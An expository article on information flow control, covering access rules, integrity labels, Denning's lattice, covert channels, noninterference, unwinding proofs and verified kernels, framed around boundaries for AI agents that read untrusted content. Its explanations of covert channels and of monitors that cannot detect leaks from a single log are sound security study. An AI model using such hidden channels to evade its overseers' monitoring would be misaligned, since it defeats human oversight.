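# Noninterference and information flow control as models for informational boundaries around AI

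## Labels, lattices and what a flow policy says

Information flow control is the branch of computer security concerned with where information may travel in a system, and therefore who may learn or influence what. Its central definition, noninterference, describes a complete boundary, where what one party does makes no difference to what another can observe. Researchers have studied these ideas since the 1970s, for operating systems, programming languages and hardware, and they know a good deal about where they fail. The subject now matters for AI too, because software agents built on language models read private mail, open web pages written by strangers and then act on what they have read. Some writers on AI safety have gone further and proposed defining safety itself as respect for the boundaries of people and other agents. Whether the theory can specify boundaries that a capable AI must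 respect depends largely on what its parts assume. The oldest parts are its labels and its rules for reading and writing.

The theory divides a system into domains, such as users, running programs or parts of programs, and a policy allows or forbids flows of information between them. Domains and pieces of data carry labels, which record who may read the data or how much to trust its source. The smallest useful policy has two labels, high and low, and permits every flow except from high to low. This protects high information from an observer at the low level.

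Labels protect confidentiality, which means keeping secrets from unauthorised readers, and integrity, which means keeping untrusted data from influencing trusted decisions. In a payroll system, confidentiality stops employees from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity stops them from changing their own.

### Who may open a file, and where its contents go

Most systems protect data by access control: a list records who may open each file, and the machine consults the list at every attempt. In 1993 Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, used three users to show how little this settles. Tom has a file called Private. He lets Dick read it and does not let Harry. Dick copies the contents into a new file, and since he owns the copy he can open it to Harry. Nobody has broken a rule about Private. Dick may not even know what has happened, because if he uses a text editor that Harry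 wrote, the editor can make the copy and grant the permission while Dick types. (Security engineers call such a program, which does its advertised job and something else besides, a Trojan horse.)

Tom's list controlled who could open the file, but he cared about where its contents ended up. Controlling that is flow control. Information can also leak without being copied. Kozyri, Chong and Myers (2022), in *Expressing Information Flow Properties*, imagine a social network user, Alice, who does not want her coworkers to learn which groups she has joined. The network can hide or encrypt her membership list, and her boss may still start seeing advertisements for broccoli on the day she joins "Broccoli Fans". The secret has reached the boss through a value the system computed from it, and neither the access list nor the encryption covers that value.

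Military computing produced the best-known early answer. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical model of secure computing at the MITRE Corporation, a contractor to the US Air Force, and extended it in later volumes. The model has subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, which are files and other containers. Each has a level, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. Two rules govern access:

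- No reading up (the "simple security property"): a subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at or above the object's.
- No writing down (the "\*-property", pronounced "star-property"): a subject may write to an object only if the object's level is at or above the subject's.

The first rule copies the world of paper files, and the second exists because of Trojan horses. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, quotes the original motive for it: the model offers "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself", so a malicious program could pour classified material into a container with a lower label. Suppose Tom and Dick have secret clearance and Harry has none. If Dick runs Harry's editor at the secret level, the editor can read Private, but it can write only to files at secret or above, which Harry's programs cannot read. If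 Dick runs it at the unclassified level, it cannot read Private at all. (Had Harry held secret clearance too, the two rules would not have stopped him. They govern flows between labels and ignore flows within one.)

These are access rules, and they enforce a flow policy only by assuming that a program might put anything it has read into anything it writes. A program running at the secret level may not write a public weather report, even if the report has nothing to do with the secrets. The original model softened this in two ways. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell 1974), the third volume of the MITRE series, separated a subject's current level from its maximum clearance, so that a cleared user can temporarily work at a lower level. It also exempted "trustworthy" subjects from the second rule, on condition that somebody first demonstrates that they will not leak. The second rule does not apply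 to people, because a cleared person is trusted to leave secrets out of a public document, and that trust does not extend to programs. An AI agent fits this division badly, because it is exposed to hidden instructions as other programs are, but its users want to give it the discretion of a cleared person.

### Integrity turns the rules upside down

The two rules allow an unclassified program to overwrite a secret file, since that is a write upwards. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977), another MITRE report, illustrates this problem with a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs consult it and a few emergency logistics programs depend on it, so nearly everyone should be able to read it but very few should be able to alter it. No secrecy level achieves both. With a low label, every program can read the database, but low-level programs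 can also write to it. A higher label makes matters worse, because fewer programs can then read it and more can write to it.

Biba's remedy was a second set of labels for integrity, with both rules reversed. Under his strict integrity policy, a subject may read only objects at or above its own integrity level and write only to objects at or below it. The ban on writing up blocks direct sabotage, which Biba compared to a knife attack, and the ban on reading down blocks indirect sabotage, which he compared to poisoning someone's food. For example, a trusted program that runs a stranger's subroutine may do the damage itself.

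To prove this, suppose information passes along a chain in which each subject sᵢ reads object oᵢ and then writes to object oᵢ₊₁. The reading rule gives integrity(sᵢ) ≤ integrity(oᵢ), and the writing rule gives integrity(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ integrity(sᵢ). So integrity(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ integrity(oᵢ) at every step, and the last object cannot have higher integrity than the first.

Strict integrity stops a trusted program from reading many objects, so Biba also described looser policies. Under a "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but reading something of lower integrity drops the program to that level. Biba objected that a program can lose the right to modify files it needs halfway through its work, and that only a restart restores it. Under a "ring" policy, a program may read anything and keeps its level, but it must check its own input. Designers of AI agents face much the same options when an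 agent opens a web page of unknown origin.

For Biba, a subsystem has integrity when others can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. Someone outside the system must first establish that the program behaves properly, and Biba left the problem of internally faulty or malicious programs to a separate discipline, program verification. Integrity labels can keep a distrusted program away from important data, but they can't show whether a program deserves the trust its label expresses, which is the difficult part for a trained AI model.

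### Denning's lattice

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) left out the military detail and asked what form any flow policy must take. The model has storage objects, processes, a set of labels (Denning calls them "security classes"), a flow relation and a join. The flow relation A → B means that information labelled A may move into a place labelled B. The join A ⊕ B is the label that anything computed from A-data and B-data must carry. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that violates the relation.

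The flow relation → and the combining operator ⊕ must satisfy several conditions. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, because a program could copy the data in two steps, and forbidding the direct copy while allowing both steps would be inconsistent. If information may flow both ways between two labels, one of them is redundant. A must be able to flow to A ⊕ B. Otherwise, for variables a and b labelled A and B, the statement c := a + b could be legal while c := a was not, even though the two do the same thing when b is zero. If A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊕ B must be able to flow to C, because a program can copy a and b into separate C-labelled variables and multiply them there. These last two conditions make A ⊕ B the least label at or above both A and B. If the set of labels is also finite and has a lowest member, where public constants belong, the labels form a lattice.

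A compiler or an operating system can check each operation by itself, because transitivity guarantees that any sequence of permitted operations also follows the policy. In the Bell–LaPadula rules, which are a special case, a process p may read a only if a's label can flow to p's, and may write b only if p's label can flow to b's. Information can therefore pass from a to b through p only if a's label can flow to b's.

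Four people, A, B, C and D, are enough for a worked example. Let a label be the set of people who may read the data. Moving data must never add a reader, so X → Y holds exactly when Y is a subset of X. A program now merges a budget that A, B and C may read with a staff report that B, C and D may read. The merged document needs a label to which both sources can flow, and four labels qualify: {B, C}, {B}, {C} and the empty set. The least of them is {B, C}, because data with that label can still move to any of the other three. Hence

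{A, B, C} ⊕ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A drops out because A may not see the staff report, and D drops out because D may not see the budget. Denning's own subset example orders labels the opposite way. Its labels are sets of content types, such as medical, financial and criminal records, and the join is a union, so a file that mixes medical and financial data is labelled with both.

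Adding a third source that only A and D may read makes the join the empty set, so nobody may open the resulting document. A join never moves down the lattice, so long computations tend to end up with labels that few readers can satisfy. These labels can also be stricter than the data requires, because Denning's join depends on the labels of the inputs and ignores the function that combines them. For example, a secret number multiplied by zero yields a zero labelled secret. Some organisations therefore want a controlled way to lower labels. Sandhu describes a policy under which secret data may reach the public only through a sanitising process. This policy is not transitive, so it falls outside the lattice framework.

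Lattices also combine. Pair every label from one with every label from another, compare the pairs component by component, and the result is again a lattice. Sandhu reports a military example in which four levels and eight project categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use. The same construction reconciles secrecy with Biba's integrity, provided that untrusted data counts as higher than trusted data. Two secrecy labels and two integrity labels then give four points, and information may flow only upwards along the lines:

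```
            secret, untrusted
             /             \
   secret, trusted     public, untrusted
             \             /
             public, trusted
```

Public, trusted data can go anywhere. The two middle points are incomparable, so a program labelled secret and trusted can neither read public, untrusted data nor write to it. Combining a confidential customer record (secret, trusted) with a page from the open web (public, untrusted) produces a result labelled with their join, the top point (secret, untrusted). That result must not reach the public, and no trusted decision may depend on it.

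### Confinement and covert channels

All of this assumes that the system knows every path along which information can move. Ryan notes in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that the Bell–LaPadula rules keep information from flowing downwards provided that reads and writes are the only kinds of access and each carries information in only one direction.

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had already shown why the condition is hard to meet. In the confinement problem, a customer gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data on to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence for a complaint. Some leaks are crude, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others use things not normally thought of as messages. For example, the service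 can encode data in its bill, since the owner must receive a copy.

A service can also leak data through file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file that another program already has open, so "open" and "closed" can stand for one and zero. Lampson used three files. The service sets the first to the bit it wants to send and opens the second to signal that the bit is ready. The owner's program tries to open the first file, notes whether the system refuses, and opens the third to acknowledge. Both then reset their signals and start on the next bit. The service needs only read access to files that its owner can write, and the Bell–LaPadula rules permit reading down.

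Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds: storage that the operating system maintains (including the file locks), legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". His example of a covert channel was system load. A service can vary how heavily it uses the disk, and a program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. The signal is noisy, but with a suitable code, any nonzero effect is enough to send data reliably.

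Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because even a request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead letting the customer specify in advance everything the service feeds into its bill and the covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Steven Lipner's 1975 reply, as lecture notes from Purdue University summarise it, concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones carried an unreasonable performance penalty. Sandhu put the capacity of unmitigated covert channels as high as several million bits per second.

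Changes to labels can leak information. If a secret program may raise an unclassified file to secret, it can send a bit to unclassified programs by making the file disappear from their view. Denning noticed the same problem with labels that change as a program runs, and left covert channels such as system load outside the lattice model.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A security argument that depends on such a list is no more reliable than the list. The lattice does not help, because it specifies which flows a system may allow but not what counts as a flow. Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, a handbook for the US National Computer Security Center, criticized the 1970s models for referring to information flow without defining it. Noninterference defines flow without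 a list of channels, by comparing what low observes under different actions by high.

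## Noninterference and the unwinding proof

The comparison comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They complained that the literature offered many "security models" without explaining what a security model was. They distinguished a model, which describes what a system does, from a policy, which lists the flows that its owners forbid. The Bell–LaPadula rules combine the two. In Goguen and Meseguer's scheme, a policy consists entirely of noninterference assertions, each stating that a certain group of users, using certain commands, has no effect on what another group sees. Military secrecy then needs one assertion per level, namely that users at or above that level do not interfere with users below it.

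In one of their examples, the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a file F do not interfere with a user u. Nobody can then use these commands to change what u reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to u that it does not exist, whatever other users do. Returning "permission denied" after somebody creates F would violate noninterference, because the changed response would reveal that F exists.

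Goguen and Meseguer also objected to exempting "trusted processes" from a policy, as the Bell–LaPadula model did. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to leave any program unrestricted, and wanted designers to state exactly how a trusted process may affect the rest of the system and then verify that it complies.

### The definition

Later work mostly uses the notation that Rushby (1992) set out in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. It treats a computer as a machine that moves from state to state:

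- There is a set of states, with an initial state s₀, a set of actions and a set of outputs.
- step(s, a) is the state that follows when someone performs action a in state s, and output(s, a) is the result that this person gets back.
- run(s, α) is the state that the machine reaches from s after a whole sequence of actions α.
- dom(a) is the domain that performs a.
- u ⇝ v means that domain u may interfere with domain v. Every domain may interfere with itself.

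Since step is a function, the same actions always lead to the same state. The function purge(α, v) removes from the sequence α every action whose domain may not interfere with v. Under the two-label policy, where low ⇝ high but high may not interfere with low, purge(α, low) removes all of high's actions and purge(α, high) removes nothing.

A system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

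output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Rushby describes the final action, a, as an experiment that a domain performs to learn something about the preceding actions, α. If the result would have been the same without the actions the domain is not allowed to know about, the experiment reveals nothing about them.

The condition compares only the last output, but α ranges over all sequences, so every output is covered as the last one of some sequence. Rushby notes that letting the observer see all its outputs along the way gives an equivalent definition. The covert-channel guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series from the US National Computer Security Center, explains that purge deletes all of high's past actions, not just the latest, because a system that reports high's input to low several steps later leaks just as much as one that reports it immediately.

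### A disk that two programs share

*Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin for engineers of the Multics operating system, describes a classic leak in which a high program and a low program share a disk pack. The high program either takes the last free block or leaves it, and the low program then requests a block to find out whether the disk is full.

As an example, suppose high and low share a disk with two blocks. A state is a pair (h, l), where h and l are the numbers of blocks that high and low hold, and the initial state is s₀ = (0, 0). High requests a block with action H, and low requests one with action L. If a block is free, the machine adds one to the requester's count and outputs "granted". Otherwise it leaves the state unchanged and outputs "disk full".

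Now suppose high requests two blocks and low then requests one, so α is HH and a is L. Purging high's actions from α leaves the empty sequence.

```
full run:    output(run(s₀, HH), L)             = output((2, 0), L) = "disk full"
purged run:  output(run(s₀, purge(HH, low)), L) = output((0, 0), L) = "granted"
```

The outputs differ, so the system is insecure. High can send a 1 by taking both blocks and a 0 by taking only one. If it can also delete files, it can free the space and send the next bit.

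The low program never read a high file and the high program never wrote to a low one, so both followed the Bell–LaPadula rules. The leak runs through the count of free blocks, which those rules don't treat as an object. Labeling the count would not make the disk comply, because the rules would not let low's requests depend on a high count or high's requests change a low one.

Loepere's repair gives each program its own limit and keeps the sum of the limits within the size of the disk. With a limit of one block each, low's first request succeeds whatever high has done, and both lines of the calculation end in "granted". If an administrator instead allots two blocks to high and one to low on the same two-block disk, high can again use up the space and low can again notice.

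Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues discuss a drawback of quotas in *Nickel* (2018), a paper on a framework for verifying systems of this kind. A small fixed quota limits what a program can do, and a large one ties up space that others could have used. Their operating system kernel, NiStar, organises resources into containers and lets a thread (a running strand of a program) move quota between two containers if the policy allows the thread to access both.

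Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe a similar leak to the one through disk space, in a system call that starts new threads and numbers them in order. Two threads are forbidden to communicate, but the first starts a thread and receives number 3. The second then starts x threads, and the first starts one more. Its number is x + 4, so the first thread can work out x. If the second thread's actions had been purged, the number would have been 4. An engineer who worked on such leaks in Multics drew the general lesson, in a recollection on the Multicians site, that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

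Multics engineers graded channels by speed. Loepere reports that the US evaluation standard they were trying to meet required them to remove or slow down any channel faster than 100 bits per second, but only to note in the administrator's manual any channel carrying between 1 and 10 bits per second. Noninterference has no such grades, so a disk that leaks one bit a year fails in the same way as one that leaks a million bits a second.

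### Proof by single steps

One bad sequence of actions is enough to show that a system is insecure, so proving it secure means ruling out infinitely many. In *Unwinding and Inference Control*, Goguen and Meseguer (1984) showed how to do this by examining one action at a time. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of security*, still presents unwinding as a powerful technique for such proofs.

The method needs a view for each domain. For domain u, the verifier chooses an equivalence relation on states, written s ≈ᵤ t, meaning that s and t look alike to u. In Rushby's version, the unwinding theorem states that a system is secure if three conditions hold for every domain u:

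- Output consistency: if s ≈ᵤ t and u performs a, then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- Step consistency: if s ≈ᵤ t, then step(s, a) ≈ᵤ step(t, a) for every action a.
- Local respect: if dom(a) may not interfere with u, then s ≈ᵤ step(s, a).

If two states look the same to u, they must give u the same outputs and must still look the same to u after the same action is taken in both. If the policy forbids an action from affecting u, that action must not change what u sees.

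The proof establishes a slightly stronger claim by induction on the length of α: if s ≈ᵤ t, then run(s, α) ≈ᵤ run(t, purge(α, u)). For the empty sequence, the runs end in s and t, which are equivalent by assumption. For the inductive step, we assume the claim for all sequences of length n and consider an action a followed by a sequence α of length n.

Suppose first that dom(a) ⇝ u. Purge keeps a, so both runs perform it, and step consistency gives step(s, a) ≈ᵤ step(t, a). The claim for α then applies to these two states, so the runs end in states that look alike to u.

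Suppose instead that dom(a) may not interfere with u. Purge deletes a, so the first run moves to step(s, a) while the second stays at t. Local respect gives s ≈ᵤ step(s, a). Since s ≈ᵤ t and the relation is an equivalence, step(s, a) ≈ᵤ t, and the claim for α applies again.

Finally, let the full run and the purged run both start from s₀, and let u be the domain that performs the last action. The runs end in states that look alike to u, so by output consistency u gets the same output from both, as the security condition requires.

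The shared disk must break at least one of the three conditions, and which one depends on the view that the verifier gives low. If low sees only l, its own number of blocks, then (1, 0) and (2, 0) look alike to low, yet a request by low succeeds in the first state and fails in the second, so output consistency fails. Step consistency fails too, since low ends up with one block in one case and none in the other. The verifier can repair this by adding the number of free blocks to low's view. Low's outputs then depend only on what low sees, and so does every later value of l and of the free count, so output consistency and step consistency both hold. But when high takes a block, the free count drops and low's view changes. Local respect fails because high's action has altered something that low's answers depend on, which is exactly the leak.

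When the quotas fit the disk, l is enough as low's view. Low's answer depends only on l, each action's effect on l depends only on l, and high's requests do not change l. The verifier can use the entire state as high's view, because the policy lets low interfere with high and so local respect requires nothing there. These few checks prove noninterference for request sequences of any length.

Rushby also proved a converse, that every secure system has views that satisfy the three conditions, so a system with no such views is insecure. Let two reachable states look alike to u when no further sequence of actions ending with one of u's could give u different outputs from them. Inserting a forbidden action into a sequence does not change what purge leaves, so in a secure system u's outputs stay the same and local respect holds. The other two conditions follow almost directly from this definition.

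Finding the views is the hard part for a large system. *The Rainbow Books* called manual noninterference analysis impractical for systems of significant size, and better suited to isolated trusted programs than to kernels with many shared variables. The Nickel framework automates the checking with a theorem prover, and when a condition fails, it produces a counterexample showing the action and states that violate it. As with the disk, the developer must then work out whether the interface leaks or the chosen view was wrong.

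### What the definition gains over access rules

Bell and LaPadula described a mechanism, and Rushby points out that their rules give no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate. The model does not define "observe" and "alter", so someone could swap their meanings, satisfy every rule and build a system that leaks information. The model also does not treat the access table as an object, and two of Bell and LaPadula's rules for changing permissions in Multics allowed information to leak.

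Noninterference does not mention reading, writing, files or tables, so the same policy applies to a kernel, a database or an office that works on paper. We can also use it to show when the older rules work. Rushby adds the assumptions that what an action returns depends only on locations its domain may observe, that any new value it writes depends only on such locations, and that it changes only locations its domain may alter. If the access table is also fixed, the bans on reading up and writing down satisfy the unwinding conditions, so the system is secure. The shared disk violates the first assumption because low's answer depends on a count that low may not observe.

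The definition also covers every sequence of actions, including those a tester would miss but a clever attacker would find. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved information flow security for the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel. They could therefore assume that all the software running on it was malicious and colluding. Much of the appeal for AI is that the proof holds for a compartment containing a trained model just as it does for one containing a text editor, and nobody has to establish the model's goals first.

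The result holds only for what the machine description includes. Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the machine are correct, and their proof does not cover fine-grained timing. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues exclude timing, sound and energy use. The result also depends on what somebody has decided to count as an output.

Another difference from access rules concerns evidence. A forbidden read shows up in the log of a single run, but interference does not, because the definition compares two runs. Take the record in which high requests two blocks successfully, low requests one, and the answer is "disk full". On the shared disk this is half of a leak. But a disk that reserves both blocks for high and none for low would produce the same record, and that disk is secure, since low hears "disk full" whatever high does. No monitor that reads only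 the record could tell the two apart. (Properties of this kind have a general theory, which matters most for refinement.)

Verification tools therefore work with pairs of runs. *Sockeye* (2025), a system for checking hardware configurations against the manufacturers' manuals, expresses noninterference by creating two copies of a chip. It assumes that the copies agree on everything low may see, and requires that they still agree on it after the chip's set-up code has run.

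### What verified systems prove

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, lists assumptions implicit in the 1982 definition: the initial state contains no sensitive information, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only through outputs. The first assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a file server starts up with a secret file that anyone can read. Purging high's actions doesn't remove the file, so low reads the same secret in both runs, and the system satisfies the definition.

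Designers of real systems often care more about stored data than about who did what, and they have adjusted the definition of noninterference accordingly. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared eleven formally verified systems in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* (2020) and found four kinds of specification, all called noninterference, often with further small variations.

| Specification | What it compares | Systems |
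|---|---|---|
| Purge-based noninterference | One starting state; the full run and the purged run | Block Access Controller, PROSPER, Reflex, NiStar |
| Nonleakage | Two starting states that look alike; the same actions from each | seL4, Ironclad |
| Output and step consistency | Two states that look alike, before and after one action | CertiKOS, SFSCQ, Komodo |
| Output consistency, weak step consistency and local respect | The same, plus one state before and after a forbidden action | Later ports of CertiKOS and Komodo |

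Nonleakage hides the contents of other domains but not the fact that they have acted. Purge-based noninterference therefore suits a designer better who wants to hide whether a process has allocated memory, while nonleakage better suits one who wants to hide what the memory contains. Weak step consistency requires two states that look alike to an observer to still look alike after an action only if they also looked alike to the domain that acted. This suits policies with a trusted intermediary.

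The shared disk shows how much the choice can matter. When low's view included the free count, the disk failed local respect but satisfied output consistency and step consistency. The leaky disk therefore meets a specification that consists of only those last two conditions. It also satisfies nonleakage if the model treats high's requests as inputs from outside, because both runs then contain the same requests.

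Murray and colleagues chose nonleakage for seL4 because of its scheduler, which gives each partition (an isolated compartment) a fixed amount of time in a fixed order. The scheduler therefore always has a record of how many steps each partition has taken, and it may influence every partition. A purge-based condition would have forbidden partitions from getting these step counts, which the design makes available to all of them. The model also avoids the gap shown by the disk example. A partition's next action depends on its own contents, so hiding the contents also hides what kind of action it takes. Only the number of steps is available to other partitions, and the timetable fixes that number in advance. Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4, has since extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm processors, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

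Other variations that Nelson and colleagues examined leave larger gaps:

- Komodo protects enclaves, which are regions of memory that the operating system manages but should not be able to read or influence. Its integrity condition is step consistency for the enclave. This stops the operating system from overwriting an enclave's memory with data that the enclave cannot see, but not from overwriting it with zeros, since two states that looked alike before will look alike afterwards. Adding local respect rules this out, as the later port does.
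- SFSCQ, a file system, keeps the contents of users' files secret from one another. It treats the existence and length of a file as public, and it relies on a separate proof to stop users from overwriting each other's files.
- CertiKOS, a kernel, covers processes that already exist. Its specification does not cover what flows from a process to a new one that it creates.

SFSCQ also has to let Alice give a file to Bob. Two states that differ only in the contents of Alice's file look the same to Bob until she transfers it, so this legitimate command breaks step consistency. The developers added an exception for it. Nelson and colleagues warn that someone must audit such exceptions, and that relaxing the single-step conditions for some operations but not others means they no longer imply a guarantee about whole runs.

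The views need auditing for a similar reason in nonleakage and when the single-step conditions are themselves the specification. In both cases the views determine what the theorem means, so a verifier who puts too much into low's view gets a valid proof of a weaker guarantee. Unwinding proofs of purge-based noninterference don't need this audit, because any views that satisfy the conditions prove the theorem.

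The practice continues in commercial systems. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared servers, has a machine-checked proof of a "noninterference-style property", according to *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the description of a tutorial at the 2026 PLDI conference. Under this property, a virtual machine's state stays secret from an observer defined in a particular way, except for flows that the designers chose to permit.

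## Noninterference for nondeterministic systems

The purge definition assumes that the same actions always lead to the same state, and many systems break this assumption. Two threads may run in either order, a cipher draws random keys, a language model samples its words, and a specification may leave a choice for the programmer to settle later. In such systems, "the output after α" is not a single value. For example, a machine that ignores high and sends low the result of a coin flip may output 0 in the full run and 1 in the purged run, although nothing has leaked.

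One way to extend noninterference to nondeterministic systems is to compare sets of outputs, requiring that whatever low may see after α, it could also see after purge(α, low). This condition misses some leaks because, as von Oheimb points out in *Information Flow Control Revisited* (2004), purging only removes high's actions and never inserts any. That does no harm in a deterministic machine, where the outputs must be equal, because equality is symmetric and containment between sets is not. Suppose high has a button, and the machine sends low a 0 if high has pressed it and a random bit otherwise. After a press low can see only 0, which it could also have seen without one, so the machine satisfies the condition. But a low user who receives a 1 knows that high had not pressed the button.

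Researchers therefore began to ask which high behaviours are compatible with what low has seen. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) expresses this question in terms of traces. Low knows how the system works, so it can list every trace whose low events are exactly those it saw, in the same order. The actual trace must be on this list. A security property specifies which other traces must also be on it, so that low cannot rule them out. Such properties are possibilistic because they depend on which traces can occur, not on how likely each one is.

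### What low must be unable to rule out

Sutherland's nondeducibility (1986) is the most general of the early definitions. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* present it in terms of possible worlds. A world is one complete run, and an information function extracts something from a run, such as everything low saw. Information flows from f₁ to f₂ if, for some run w, some value of f₂ occurs in no run that agrees with w on f₁, so someone who knows f₁(w) can rule that value out. No information flows exactly when every value of f₁ occurs together with every value of f₂ in some run. A system is nondeducibility secure if no information flows between high's inputs and low's events.

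For deterministic systems with one high and one low user, this agrees with noninterference. Under nondeducibility, low's observations must be compatible with high having done nothing, which is the purged run. Conversely, if every run looks to low like its purged version, low can't tell which inputs high gave. The definitions part company over encryption. If one high user writes a message, another supplies random bits and low sees the two combined, purging changes what low sees, yet low can rule out no message. (Low also can't rule one out if the "random" bits are 0 in 99% of cases, a weakness of every possibilistic property.)

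McCullough's generalized noninterference (1987) also accounts for the order of events. If high inputs are inserted or deleted anywhere in a trace, the result may no longer be a trace of the system, but it must be possible to make it one by changing only high outputs.

O'Halloran's noninference is simpler. Deleting every high event from a trace must leave a trace that the system can also produce. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) introduced generalized noninference, which deletes only the high inputs and lets the high outputs vary. Separability, from the same paper, requires that any high behaviour can occur alongside any low behaviour, as if the two users had separate machines.

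Restrictiveness, which McCullough came to prefer, applies the unwinding idea to nondeterministic machines. It requires a view for low with two features:

- If two states look alike and receive input sequences with the same low inputs, the resulting states look alike, whatever high inputs the sequences contain.
- If two states look alike and one can produce some sequence of outputs, the other can produce a sequence with the same low outputs, and the resulting states again look alike.

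McCullough preferred restrictiveness because it still holds when designers connect systems. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) built a set of verification tools on it in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*.

Two small machines show how these properties differ. On the button machine, let h be a press and let 0 and 1 be the bit that low receives. If high presses at most once and low receives one bit, the complete traces are

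T = {0, 1, h0, 0h, 1h}.

The trace h1 is missing because a press forces the bit to 0. The other machine adapts an example from Zakinthinos and Lee. It sends notices to low and must record each one in a high journal before sending the next. It takes no high input, so it has nothing to leak. In the table, low(t), high(t) and highin(t) stand for the low events, high events and high inputs of a trace t, in their original order.

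| Property | Requirement for all traces t and u in T | Button | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeducibility | Some v in T has low(v) = low(t) and highin(v) = highin(u) | Passes | Passes |
| Generalized noninference | Some v in T has low(v) = low(t) and no high inputs | Passes | Passes |
| Noninference | low(t) is in T | Passes | Fails |
| Generalized noninterference | Every interleaving of low(t) with high inputs becomes a trace in T once suitable high outputs are added | Fails | Passes |
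| Restrictiveness | A view with the two features above exists | Fails | Passes |
| Separability | Every interleaving of low(t) with high(u) is in T | Fails | Fails |

The button machine satisfies nondeducibility because 1h is a trace, so a low user who sees 1 can't rule out that the high user pressed the button at some point, perhaps afterwards. Generalized noninterference also requires h1 to be a trace, so it detects the leak. The journal machine fails noninference because it can't send two notices without an entry between them.

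Separability is the strongest of these properties, leaving aside restrictiveness, which works on states and is harder to rank. Separability implies both generalized noninterference and noninference, and each of those implies generalized noninference. The two machines show that neither generalized noninterference nor noninference implies the other. Restrictiveness implies generalized noninterference, which implies nondeducibility.

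Separability rejects many harmless systems because it also forbids low from influencing high. Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, give a four-trace example in which each user repeatedly enters the same bit. Low gets its own bit back, and high gets the XOR of the two bits. Any high input can accompany anything low sees, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. But high can enter 1 and receive 0 only if low enters 1, so separability fails, even though information flows only from low to high, which the policy allows.

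Zakinthinos and Lee's compromise, the "perfect security property", requires that low's events could have occurred without any high events, and that whenever a high event could happen next, it could happen without ruling out any of the low events that follow. High outputs may therefore depend on what low has done. They argued that this is the weakest property that allows no information to flow from high to low. However, its first requirement is noninference, so the journal machine fails even though it leaks nothing. A journal whose entries may lag behind the notices would pass.

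One reason the definitions vary, according to Ryan, is that saying low can't notice a difference in high's behaviour requires a notion of when two processes are equivalent, and theoretical computer science has many such notions. He argues that unwinding is one of them, bisimulation, under another name.

### A secure-looking machine that sends any message

In 1990 Wittbold and Johnson described a system that satisfies nondeducibility and still lets high tell low anything it likes. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, write it as a short program that repeats three steps. It picks a random bit x and shows it to high, reads a bit y from high, and sends x XOR y to low. One round can go in four ways:

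| x, shown to high | y, entered by high | x XOR y, sent to low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Low never sees x. Whether it receives 0 or 1, high may have entered either bit, and the same is true in every later round. Low can therefore deduce nothing about high's inputs.

High, however, sees x before choosing y. To send a bit z, it enters y = z XOR x, and low receives

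x XOR y = x XOR (z XOR x) = z.

Suppose the message is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the machine happens to show high 0, 1, 1, 0. High enters 1, 1, 0, 1, and low receives 1, 0, 1, 1 without error. The secret z is never an input to the machine, so protecting the inputs does not protect it.

The order of input and output matters. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, compare this program with one that reads y before it shows x. The same four combinations occur, but high must now choose y before it knows x, so it can't control what low receives. They also note that Shannon studied the same machine much earlier, in work on how information available to the sender can raise a channel's capacity.

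This matters even when High is not a spy. In an example that Clark and Hunt credit to David Sands, Alice gives a website her credit card number. The site encrypts the number with a random key, displays the result as a "special offer" code and invites her to enter it later for a discount. When she does, the site decrypts the code and sends her card number to Bob. Bob's observations are compatible with every pair of inputs Alice could have made, so the site provably satisfies nondeducibility.

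Wittbold and Johnson's repair was to protect high's strategy instead of its inputs. A strategy is a rule that determines high's next input from everything high has seen and done so far. Let Views(π) be the set of things low might see when high follows strategy π. A system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies if

Views(π) = Views(π′) for all high strategies π and π′.

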